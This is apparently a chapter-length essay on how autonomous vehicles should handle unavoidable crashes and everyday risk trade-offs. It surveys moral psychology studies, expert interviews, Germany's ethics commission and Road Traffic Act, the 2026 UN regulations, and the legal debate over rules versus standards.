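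Time is valuable mainly because it lets people respond to reasons. In a study by Paxton and colleagues, persuasive arguments could change moral judgements, but only when people had extra time to deliberate. This is a good reason to trust a decision that people have tested against objections. A decision that took a year but was never exposed to criticism has little more authority than a quick one.

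Sütfeld and colleagues want to base a vehicle's ethical decisions on those people make in the same context. But people in that context have to decide quickly, and the experiment found that this makes them inconsistent. A designer would have to choose between copying what drivers do in a crash and copying what they would do with more time. Keeling (2017) criticised the proposal in a commentary also called *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. The reply by Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), *Response*, describes the experiment more modestly, as a test of whether virtual reality and simple models can capture how people behave. The experiment is useful evidence on that question, but the claim that vehicles should do what people do still needs its own argument.

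### Asking millions of people

The Moral Machine, an online experiment hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put dilemmas like these to many more people. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of a crash and picked the one they preferred. The people at risk differed in number, age and other respects, and some were crossing the road illegally. Frank and colleagues, who adapted its drawings for their own studies, call it the largest project of its kind, with data from millions of people.

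"The Moral Machine Experiment" (Awad et al., 2018) reported that respondents' strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their answers also differed by region. The preference for the young, for instance, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

A company that sells the same vehicle everywhere can't write a policy that follows all of these regional preferences at once. The survey's size doesn't help much, because visitors chose to take part and so don't represent their countries, and because they judged outcomes that the drawings presented as certain. A popular preference can also be unfair. If most people would rather hit an old man than a young one, old men still have a reasonable objection to a car that acts on that preference.

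### Are such choices too rare to matter?

Some researchers think these dilemmas distract from more important work, either because better technology will prevent them or because they will rarely occur. Milford, Malgir and colleagues reply in *All things equal* (2025) that people drive billions of miles every year, so deadly situations are bound to arise, especially while autonomous vehicles share the road with human drivers.

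The size of a fleet strengthens this reply. Suppose a dilemma occurs once in 10,000 years of driving. No individual driver needs to worry about it. But the roughly 3,000 vehicles running the Waymo system involved in the Santa Monica crash would together encounter it about once every three years, and a fleet of a million vehicles would encounter it a hundred times a year.

Still, this shows only that such situations will arise, and a vehicle can't act on a dilemma it fails to recognise. In Tempe, Uber's software could not determine whether it had detected a vehicle or a bicycle. A policy that depends on the victims' ages would be useless to a system in that state. A company would also probably save more lives by making its vehicles slow down beside a row of parked cars than by refining how they choose whom to hit.

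The more convincing reply is that ordinary driving raises the same moral question in a milder form. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a crosswalk that the vehicle can't see properly. Slowing down protects anyone who might be about to cross, but it delays the traffic behind. Overtaking a cyclist saves the passenger time but puts the cyclist at greater risk. Such choices rarely kill anyone, but a vehicle makes them constantly, and each one shifts a little risk from one person to another. Some motion planners already weigh these risks numerically. Designers still have to decide how much risk each road user should bear, even though the critics are right that forced choices between victims are a poor starting point for design.

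### What experts say when pressed

If deliberation led to agreement, we might expect to find it among the people who build and regulate these vehicles. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 of them, including 33 with direct experience of developing autonomous vehicles and three from regulatory bodies. The interviews used two scenarios. In one, a vehicle comes round a blind bend and has to hit one of two pedestrians in the road. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the vehicle, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed details, for example by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, and asked whether the expert would decide differently.

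| What the experts did when the details changed | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept their opinion in both stories | 13 |
| Changed it in both | 8 |
| Changed it in one | 8 |
| Wavered without committing to a new opinion | 11 |
| Avoided giving a clear answer | 6 |

The experts' reasons differed as much as their answers. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives. Ten stressed the rules of the road, and ten asked who had taken on the risk, often concluding that people who choose to ride in a vehicle should bear more of it than people walking past. Five would consider whether the possible victims were good people, and three insisted on protecting the occupant. Even experts who cared about the same thing disagreed. Several held a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road responsible for being there, while another thought the idea of jaywalking was itself unethical because it takes public space away from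 people.

Each expert spoke to an interviewer alone, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed if they'd had to write one policy together. The interviewers also varied their follow-up questions, so the numbers can't be used to rank the reasons by importance. Most of the experts worked in Western countries. But the study does show that professional knowledge doesn't produce a shared answer and that many experts hold their opinions loosely, so it would be risky for a policy writer to consult only one.

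Suryana and colleagues found more common ground by asking about everyday driving. They interviewed 18 experts, 12 of them academics, about what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, the law, fairness, comfort and local custom. The experts also watched a video of a vehicle stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. The researchers used their answers to develop a framework that lets a vehicle depart from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine something more important.

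That is enough to rule out some policies, such as one that saves the passenger two minutes by squeezing past the cyclist, but it leaves a lot undecided. An engineer can't work out from "safety first" how much room to leave, or how long to wait before crossing the line. One expert noted that a vehicle that accepted no risk at all would never move. Another wanted vehicles to uphold legal standards where local driving habits are unsafe, while a third wanted them to adapt to how people in each region drive. Both of these approaches seem sensible, but they conflict in a city where everyone ignores the lane markings.

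### Whether to judge a planned choice more harshly than a reflex

People tend to forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic. Sütfeld and colleagues attribute this to the driver's incomplete knowledge and the fraction of a second available to decide. In common-law countries, the sudden emergency doctrine makes this leniency part of the law. A driver who faces an unexpected danger need only act as a reasonable person might have acted under the same pressure, even if someone with time to reflect would have chosen more wisely. The doctrine applies only if the driver's own carelessness did not create the emergency.

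The sudden emergency doctrine, which is lenient toward people who had no time to reflect, fits programmed choices badly. An engineer who decided months ago that a vehicle should swerve did have time, so the reason for leniency is missing. A company might argue that nobody could have foreseen the situation, but a court could examine that argument without any special rule about haste. The doctrine could still help a person who grabs the steering wheel at the last moment, but it would not excuse a human driver who had caused the emergency by driving too fast.

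People should sometimes judge a choice made in advance more harshly than a reflex, but not as a general rule. Designers deserve harsher judgement when they fail to prepare for something they could easily have foreseen, as Uber failed to prepare its software for jaywalkers. Their mistakes also affect a whole fleet.

But designers, unlike drivers, can't see the actual street. It is fair to judge their policy by how well they used the time and information they had when they wrote it, not by details they couldn't have predicted or facts that investigators learned later. Nyholm and Smids mention the further possibility that planning and reacting call for different principles. Minimising expected deaths may be a sensible aim for a policy but a poor test of how well a frightened driver behaved.

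### When the law permits the lesser evil

A second legal defence, necessity, covers people who break the law to prevent something worse, for example by destroying someone else's property to escape a fire. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) examines whether necessity could cover a programmed choice. He starts from the legal distinction between excuses and justifications. An excused act was wrong, but the person isn't to blame, for instance because they were under unbearable pressure. A justified act was not wrong in the circumstances.

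An English case from 2001 shows that necessity can justify a calm decision as well as excuse a panicked one, so programmers, who also decide in advance, may be able to rely on it. Surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. Without it, both would have died within months. The court had time to hear evidence, and it allowed the operation.

The same case shows how narrow the defence is. The weaker twin would soon have died anyway, her dependence on her sister threatened her sister's life, and a public authority had approved the operation beforehand. In 1884, by contrast, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a companion, even though he was probably dying and they expected to starve otherwise.

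To find a parallel for vehicles, Santoni de Sio has to invent an elaborate crash in which six vehicles are about to fall from a bridge. An autonomous vehicle can save five of them, including itself, by pushing the sixth over the edge. This would kill a toddler inside, who would have died anyway. The programmer who planned for this might be acquitted of murder. She might also argue that she never meant to kill anyone in particular, since she couldn't know who would be in the sixth vehicle, but Santoni de Sio doubts that this argument would protect her from a lesser charge such as manslaughter. He also admits that no vehicle can sense everything the example requires.

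In more realistic cases, he distinguishes strictly between property and people. A vehicle may damage property to avoid hurting someone, as an American lorry driver did without penalty when he drove onto private land to avoid a collision. But it should not follow a policy of hitting people who would otherwise have stayed out of the crash, even if that saves more lives. Under this rule, the car in the truck case would have to stay off the pavement, although swerving might save more lives. German criminal law is similar. It justifies shifting a danger onto an uninvolved person only if the interest saved clearly outweighs the one harmed, and most German lawyers hold that lives cannot be added up for this purpose.

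Santoni de Sio argues that there may be no common measure for the value of different lives. This is his answer to the objection that it seems irrational to let five people die to spare one. Better computers could one day overcome the difficulty if it is only a lack of information, but not if lives can't be compared even in principle, or if each person has a right that others may not trade away. He adds that a policy has long-term effects that a single decision doesn't. For example, if vehicles deliberately hit the better-protected of two cars, people would have less reason to buy safe cars.

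Santoni de Sio's conclusions extend old cases to a new technology, and courts may decide otherwise. But they show a difference between forgiving a person and approving a policy. A court can excuse a terrified driver without saying that anyone else should do the same. A program applies to every vehicle that runs it, so the people who write it need a general justification. He therefore wants a public authority, preferably an elected one, to decide when a vehicle may deliberately hit someone.

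### What stays open after the discussion

A longer list of cases leaves fewer emergencies unforeseen, but one expert Milford and colleagues interviewed warned that a company trying to write down every exception would soon find it couldn't. The policy also needs a response for when nothing on the list applies, and slowing down early is usually the safest option.

People will also still disagree after the discussion. Some give priority to reducing the number of people harmed and others to following rules, and more data won't resolve this difference in values. They can often agree on who should have the final say, and in which cases. The company should record overruled objections, because the next incident may show that they were right.

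People may fully agree on a principle that a vehicle can't apply. "Cause the least harm" requires an estimate of how badly each person would be hurt, and the five experts who wanted to spare good people relied on a quality that no sensor can detect. "Drive courteously" is no easier to compute. Someone has to turn such phrases into distances, speeds and probabilities, which can reopen an argument that seemed settled. For example, people who agree that a vehicle should give cyclists plenty of room may disagree about whether that means one metre or two.

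Policies also become outdated. A rule that treats all pedestrians alike may have seemed inevitable when sensors couldn't distinguish a child from an adult, but once they can, keeping the rule is a choice that someone has to defend. One advantage of a program over the trolley problem, where everything happens once, is that people can revise it. But they will need to know why their predecessors chose as they did, and they can't learn from the code alone whether a rule reflected a moral principle or the limits of older sensors.

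## What the law already fixes

Legislators have already settled some questions that a company would otherwise decide in its emergency policy, most explicitly in Germany. International rules mostly set how safe a vehicle must be and leave its manufacturer to show that it is.

### The German commission's rules on unavoidable harm

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, the chairman of a consumer federation and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The ministry (BMVI) published their 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

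The commission put prevention first. Manufacturers should use every technical means to keep dilemmas from arising, from better brakes to confining a vehicle to places it can handle. Three rules deal with collisions that happen anyway:

- Rule 7 puts human life first. A vehicle must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to a person.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between two human lives, or program the answer in a way that is ethically beyond question.
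- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, and it adds that people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission knew that even Rule 7 could go wrong. A vehicle that avoids a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker has damaged only property, but the tanker may then spill its oil. A crash could also cut off the power to a large city. To follow the rule perfectly, a vehicle would have to trace such consequences and count the injuries they cause. The commission kept the simple version because it works in most cases and engineers could already build it, unlike the refined version.

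Rule 8 depends on the difference between excusing an act and approving it, which is also central to Santoni de Sio's argument. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may consider her circumstances and find her not culpable. The court makes that judgement afterwards and about one person, and the commission argued that programmers can't readily turn it into a general instruction for future cases. Its example is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff. If a programmer has made that choice, even if it's the right one, the person in the car dies by someone else's decision, which the commission found hard to reconcile with human autonomy.

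Rule 8 is a good reason not to build an elaborate calculation of who should die. But the car on the hillside still needs a default, because it will do something even if its makers program only braking and lane-keeping. Braking hard while staying on the road is the obvious candidate.

The commission found Rule 9 the most difficult. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had held in 2006, in a case about hijacked aircraft, that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The commission noted that programming a car is different, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. By the same reasoning, a program that minimises the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

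That condition is hard to meet. Suppose all vehicles steered towards the smaller group whenever they had to hit someone. Fewer people would die, but people who usually walk alone would benefit less than people who walk in groups, and some might be worse off than before.

The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, but compared the manufacturer to a company that makes airbags. A death from a faulty airbag is also a wrong, yet the company isn't liable if it took every safety measure that people could reasonably expect.

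The members did not fully agree on one case and asked for more research on it. If several people are already in immediate danger, such as three pedestrians in front of a car that can't stop, it seems reasonable to save as many of them as possible.

### What German law took over

Germany's parliament turned part of this into law in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, on Gesetze im Internet). An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

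Parliament neither adopted the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor required vehicles to save the greater number, so the Act leaves open the question on which the commission had failed to agree.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance published on Gesetze im Internet, adds technical requirements. A vehicle must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not treat the people outside as less important.

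These rules partly settle the case of the heavy truck, in which a car can save its five passengers only by swerving onto the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian. The duty to swerve doesn't apply, because swerving would endanger the pedestrian. The manufacturer may not program the car to put its passengers first or to consider the pedestrian's age. But neither the Act nor the ordinance settles whether five lives may count for more than one. The commission's Rule 9 would probably forbid the swerve, and a cautious manufacturer might follow it, although Parliament left that part of the rule out of the Act.

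The ordinance also contains some figures. When a vehicle predicts what others will do, it must assume that moving vehicles can slow down by at most 10 m/s². At 50 km/h, a car ahead would then need at least 9.6 metres to stop. The illustrative car that needs about 15 metres at that speed, including its reaction time, would have to follow at least 5 metres behind to avoid hitting it. (The ordinance leaves the actual following distance to the general traffic code.)

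When an autonomous vehicle has to give way, the calculated time to collision with the road user who has priority must stay above three seconds. The vehicle may therefore pull out in front of a car approaching at 50 km/h only if that car is more than 42 metres away. The manufacturer may depart from the three-second minimum, but it must give sufficient reasons for each exception and document them in a systematic safety assessment before the vehicle goes on the road.

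Germany is stricter about obeying traffic law. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in what the Act calls a minimal risk condition. It then needs the help of a technical supervisor, defined in the Act as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it (Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2026). For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane and a solid line forbids going around it, the vehicle stops, and the supervisor can approve a way past. A vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals may leave the minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates the move.

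Suryana and colleagues' framework would let a vehicle make some of these exceptions itself. The German rule reserves them for a person, which is workable because a vehicle that has stopped safely no longer needs a quick decision. However, the rule causes delays, and a vehicle that stops whenever a delivery van blocks its lane will need a lot of supervision.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the vehicles, can also require manufacturers to give it access to their software and algorithms. This partly provides what Cooper and Levy wanted, because officials who knew what to look for could find a setting such as Uber's one-second wait before a crash.

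### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum voted on two texts on June 24, 2026, because its members regulate cars in two different ways. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Draft Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing the text into its own law, and must give the forum its reasons if it finds it can't.

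Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on July 30. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by January 30, 2027, and it would enter into force on the day of its adoption. UN News had reported at the time of the vote that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes a draft of the global regulation. The draft's two most important requirements for emergencies are that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision" and that, when it can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The text sets no numerical threshold for either duty. Instead, the manufacturer has to present a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and authorities can audit the company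 or demand more tests. UNECE describes the required level of safety as at least that of a competent human driver.

UNECE's earlier rules for lane-keeping systems were much more specific and included a formula for when a system must avoid a car that cuts in. Under the new rules, a manufacturer would have to propose and defend such a limit itself.

Much also depends on what it means to "cause" a collision. Somebody could say that the girl in Santa Monica caused the crash by running into the road, or that the Waymo vehicle did by driving too fast near a school. SAE proposed guidance on this point in April and May 2026 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the proposal, if an ADS is involved in a collision during testing for approval, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show how it has dealt with the factors involved. Collisions after approval fall under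 in-service monitoring, which takes account of the law of the country where they happen, so the same crash might count differently in two countries.

On its own, the duty to reduce severity also leaves open how an engineer should compare a broken leg inside the vehicle with one outside it, or a likely minor injury with an unlikely death. Who counts among the "other road users" is also under discussion. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the matter in July. The German commission ranked highly developed animals below people but above ordinary property.

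The drafting group also listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions don't address, along with connectivity and the signals a vehicle gives to people outside. A company that relies on remote staff in an emergency will have to look to national law for requirements on them.

### How other countries and the EU compare

The European Union's regulation addresses some of the same issues in more detail. The European Commission's 2022 text defined an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Its technical annex, as adopted that year, contains two rules similar to the German ones. If human life is at risk whatever the vehicle does, the ADS may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put people inside the vehicle ahead of people outside. As amended in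 2026, the regulation still relies on both requirements for particular traffic situations and the manufacturer's own evidence. Member states keep the right to regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses human drivers as the standard. Ministers must write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The Act also requires a vehicle to drive with an "acceptably low" risk of breaking traffic law, which is more flexible than the German duty to stop.

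How much the Act leaves to manufacturers will depend largely on these principles. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on them in 2025. That year the government also moved the Act's planned implementation from 2026 to late 2027.

In early 2026, according to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation of how an ADS drives. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which makes the UN text hard to copy. An American regulator would need to turn a phrase like "unreasonable risk" into something a test can measure. In January, NHTSA asked the public whether the UN text conflicted with existing American standards and how it would affect innovation. Sidley expected that the United States would almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though it might influence what American regulators accept as good evidence. In February, a member of Congress introduced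 the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to widen NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

China helped lead the drafting of the UN rules, according to Sidley, and supported them. Like the United States, it is a party to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so the global regulation concerns it directly and Regulation No. 185 does not. In November 2023, four Chinese ministries launched a pilot scheme that allows selected automated vehicles on public roads in limited areas.

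| Rules | What they fix | What they leave to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | People come before property. No weighing by personal features, and no priority for occupants. The vehicle stops if it could continue only by breaking traffic law | Whether the number of people at risk matters, and how to estimate the risks of braking or swerving |
| UN rules of 2026 | The ADS must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of one it can't avoid | The thresholds, and the argument that the remaining risk is reasonable |
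| European Union | Overall risk no higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle, two rules on human life similar to Germany's, and requirements for particular situations | Whether to brake or steer, where exactly to stop, and much of the evidence |
| United Kingdom | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers | How to reach that level, within principles that ministers write |
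| United States (federal) | Standards for vehicle equipment, and recalls of unsafe vehicles | Almost all driving behaviour, subject to state law |

### Whether outcome standards put ethics in private hands

Regulators have good reasons to state an outcome and let companies choose the means. One company may rely on lidar and another on cameras, and a rule written around either could shut out the other. Detailed rules also tend to outlast the circumstances that justified them. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the German ordinance's requirement for a full check of each vehicle every 90 days is disproportionate. Bitkom speaks for companies that would save money under looser rules, but it may still be right that a fixed interval suits some vehicles badly.

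A safety case can also be more demanding than a test, because it has to cover everything the vehicle may reasonably encounter, while a manufacturer that knows the test can tune its vehicle to pass. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which usually knows more about its system than any official does.

Critics of outcome standards object that a total can hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 20 deaths a year, 10 inside vehicles and 10 outside. One company's automated fleet would cut this to five inside and five outside, and another's to one inside and nine outside. Both halve the total, so both pass a test of overall risk, but pedestrians and cyclists gain very little from the second. The company that chose the second design has made an ethical decision on their behalf, perhaps because passengers are its customers.

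A Mercedes representative reportedly once said that the company's self-driving cars would protect their occupants ahead of pedestrians. The German ordinance now rules out such a policy. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German commission, made the general objection in a Technical University of Munich interview, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

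Authorities examine the safety case and may reject it, so defenders of outcome standards can reply that companies don't decide alone. But assessors need a standard to judge the case against, and they can't tell from the word "unreasonable" whether it is acceptable to make passengers much safer and pedestrians only slightly safer. Two assessors could agree on every figure in the file and still disagree about that.

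The complaint is therefore strongest where the law fixes only a total. A legislature can largely answer it with rules like Germany's, which forbid favouring occupants or weighing people by age. Such rules take a few sentences, don't depend on any sensor, and won't become obsolete as software improves. A legislature can add them to an outcome standard, as the European Union did, and still let engineers decide how to meet both.

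Legislatures may also fail to agree, which may be why German law doesn't say whether a vehicle can take the number of victims into account. The manufacturer then has to choose. It should include its choice and its reasons in the documents it submits for approval, so that officials can object before the vehicle is on the road.

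## Deciding which rules to fix and which choices to leave to the vehicle

The law leaves most choices in an emergency to the manufacturer, which must then decide how many to leave to the vehicle. Lawmakers face a similar question when they regulate people. They can write a precise rule, such as a 30 km/h speed limit, or a broad standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Legal scholars have compared the two for decades, and much of their reasoning also applies to vehicles.

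### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the two by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to decide in advance exactly what it requires. A standard costs more to apply, because each driver has to work out what "reasonable care" means in the current road and weather conditions, and a court may have to do so again after a crash.

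Rules therefore cost less than standards when similar cases come up often. Suppose a rule costs 500,000 euros to research and one euro each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 50,000 euros to write and ten euros each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 50,000 uses. If the cases differ widely, lawmakers have to research many rules instead of one, so the standard stays cheaper for longer.

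Kaplow also separated two questions that are easy to confuse: when a law gets its content and how detailed that content is. A rule can be simple or detailed. A computer can instantly look up a speed limit with 400 entries for different kinds of weather and traffic, which no driver could memorise. A vehicle can therefore apply a detailed rule almost as easily as a simple one, provided its sensors can supply the facts that the rule depends on.

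Onboard judgement resembles a standard, because the vehicle works out what to do when the case arises. But people still decide how it does so. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple version of the logic they might write, in which the vehicle scores each possible path:

score of a path = sum of (severity of each outcome × probability of that outcome)

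The vehicle estimates the probabilities on the spot and takes the path with the lowest score. People have to choose the severities beforehand, which Goodall considers the hardest part morally.

### Whether machines make the choice unnecessary

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would end the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a broad goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands for all possible scenarios. Someone facing a legal choice would receive the one command that fits, which they call a micro-directive. For example, lawmakers could set a ceiling on road deaths, and drivers would receive speed limits that change with the weather and the time of day. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes the milder claim that better legal search and prediction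 reduce the uncertainty of applying standards, which can adapt to new facts.

If Casey and Niblett are right, a policy writer could state a few goals and leave the rest to the vehicle. A planner already does something like this when it turns "avoid collisions and keep moving" into steering and braking commands.

In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue that a state governing by micro-directives would give up responsibility for the content of its laws. It would order people to obey whatever the system produced, and nobody could explain a particular command as a decision the state had made for a reason. The state would also treat people as objects to manage instead of agents who can run their own lives. But they think a computer could assess learner drivers, or replace the fixed alcohol limit by measuring how badly each person is driving, without violating these principles.

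Their concern for personal autonomy matters little when a command goes to a planner, because a planner has no life of its own to direct. Their concern about responsibility still applies whenever a choice shifts risk from one person to another. A cyclist whom a vehicle has put at greater risk to protect its passenger can reasonably ask who decided that and why, and it isn't enough to answer that the system computed it.

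In practice, a ceiling on road deaths doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable, so people still have to make the decisions that the broad wording leaves open. A machine can also choose the right command only if it perceives the situation correctly.

### Why fix rules in advance

Endicott and Yeung distinguish several ways a norm can be useful. A speed limit has guidance value because drivers know what it requires. A blood alcohol limit has little guidance value, since drivers can't easily tell when they have reached it, but it has process value, because a police officer with a breathalyser can apply it with little room for arbitrary decisions. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" would have more fidelity value, meaning it would match the law's purpose more closely, but it would leave drivers subject to each officer's opinion.

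Fixed rules for vehicles are useful as guidance mainly to the people outside. A pedestrian who knows that a braking car stays in its lane can jump towards the kerb, but if the car steers wherever it computes the least harm, she may jump into its new path.

Fixed rules make testing easier. Raviv (2026), in *Rules of the Road*, proposes that American regulators require a safety case, a comprehensive set of objective performance requirements and extensive simulation. An engineer can check a rule such as "start braking within 0.3 seconds of detecting a person in the path" in a million simulated runs and count the violations. To test onboard judgement, the engineer must first decide what the right choice would have been in each run.

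The public can also debate a rule before it hurts anyone. American federal guidance from 2016, quoted in Streetsblog California's *Will US DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safe for Walking* (2016), called for transparent development of algorithms that resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. Such scrutiny guards against manufacturers' self-interest. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Outsiders might then discover the preference only from long-term crash trends.

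There is some evidence that ordinary people value predictability. Participants in *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a Finnish master's thesis (Saarinen, 2024), discussed crash dilemmas in five interviews and a group session. They preferred a vehicle that follows known rules to one that optimises the outcome, and wanted harm to fall on whoever was responsible for the danger. They also strongly opposed choosing victims by age. In earlier research, most people had preferred to minimise harm. Saarinen suggests that people may support ranking victims only when they don't have to defend it to others. The sample is too small to show what the public thinks, but this explanation is worth testing on a larger group.

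### Why leave choices to the vehicle

Rules go wrong in cases nobody imagined when writing them. Goodall illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. A vehicle that followed this law literally couldn't brake suddenly to avoid a crash, because its passengers might suffer whiplash. It might never leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk. Engineers could add a clause for each such case, but new road designs, freak accidents and changes to the vehicle would keep creating more.

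Sensible rules can also conflict. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) observe that a vehicle can usually protect people, carry its passengers and obey the traffic code all at once. But in exceptional situations, safety can conflict with the code, for example if a cyclist falls in front of the vehicle and the only free space is across a solid line.

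Goodall's main example shows what judgement can add. An automated vehicle is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane but causes a severe one if it doesn't.

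Suppose a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 5. If the bus has a 20 percent chance of swinging back, squeezing past scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, so hitting the bus, which scores 5, is better. If the chance is 60 percent, squeezing past scores 4 and is better. No fixed rule about buses on bridges would be right in both cases. A computer could do this calculation in time, though a human driver probably couldn't.

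A vehicle left to use its own judgement can also choose badly if people give it the wrong goal. Goodall describes a vehicle that minimises damage in dollars, using insurance estimates. It would hit the cheaper of two cars. Where injury is likely, it would hit the car with the better safety rating or the motorcyclist wearing a helmet, so people who had paid for protection would be more likely to be hit. The vehicle would be doing exactly what it was programmed to do, so testers looking only for malfunctions would find none.

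### Starting with rules and adding learning

Goodall proposes introducing the two approaches in stages. In the first phase, vehicles follow rules that developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists have agreed on and made public. The rules cover points few people dispute, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and they give vulnerable road users the most protection. If two options would cause similar injuries, the vehicle uses a separate safety measure to choose between them. If the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, the vehicle should "brake and evade".

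In the second phase, people score possible responses to simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and a neural network learns from their scores. A network that copied drivers instead would also learn their instinct to save themselves. The rules from the first phase still apply, and the network deals only with situations that they leave open. In the third phase, the vehicle has to explain its decisions in ordinary language so that engineers can find out why it made a mistake and correct it. Goodall compares the process to raising a child, whose parents enforce limits while the child is still learning to reason about right and wrong.

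The order is sensible, because people can inspect and argue over the rules before they trust a network to act within them. But the proposal gives the network the cases that the rules don't cover, and many of those are rare, so there will be few examples to learn from. Learning should work best for choices that are common and varied, such as how fast to pass a row of parked cars. It makes more sense to use the network for those and to give the vehicle a cautious default for cases unlike any in its training.

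"Brake and evade" is also too vague as a default, because evading one person may mean hitting another. Goodall suggests that the safety measure could start from the estimates of the value of life that doctors use, such as when choosing who receives an organ transplant. Those estimates may depend on a patient's age or health, and German law now bars vehicles from weighing people by these traits.

### Rules for when ordinary rules don't apply

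By 2026, much of the public argument was about vehicles that harm no one directly but get in the way. In the Streetsblog USA opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), Tsipursky acknowledges an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's robotaxis were in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. But crash statistics don't show how often a vehicle blocks an ambulance or a bike lane. NHTSA warned in July that driverless vehicles were repeatedly interfering with first responders, and later that month it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

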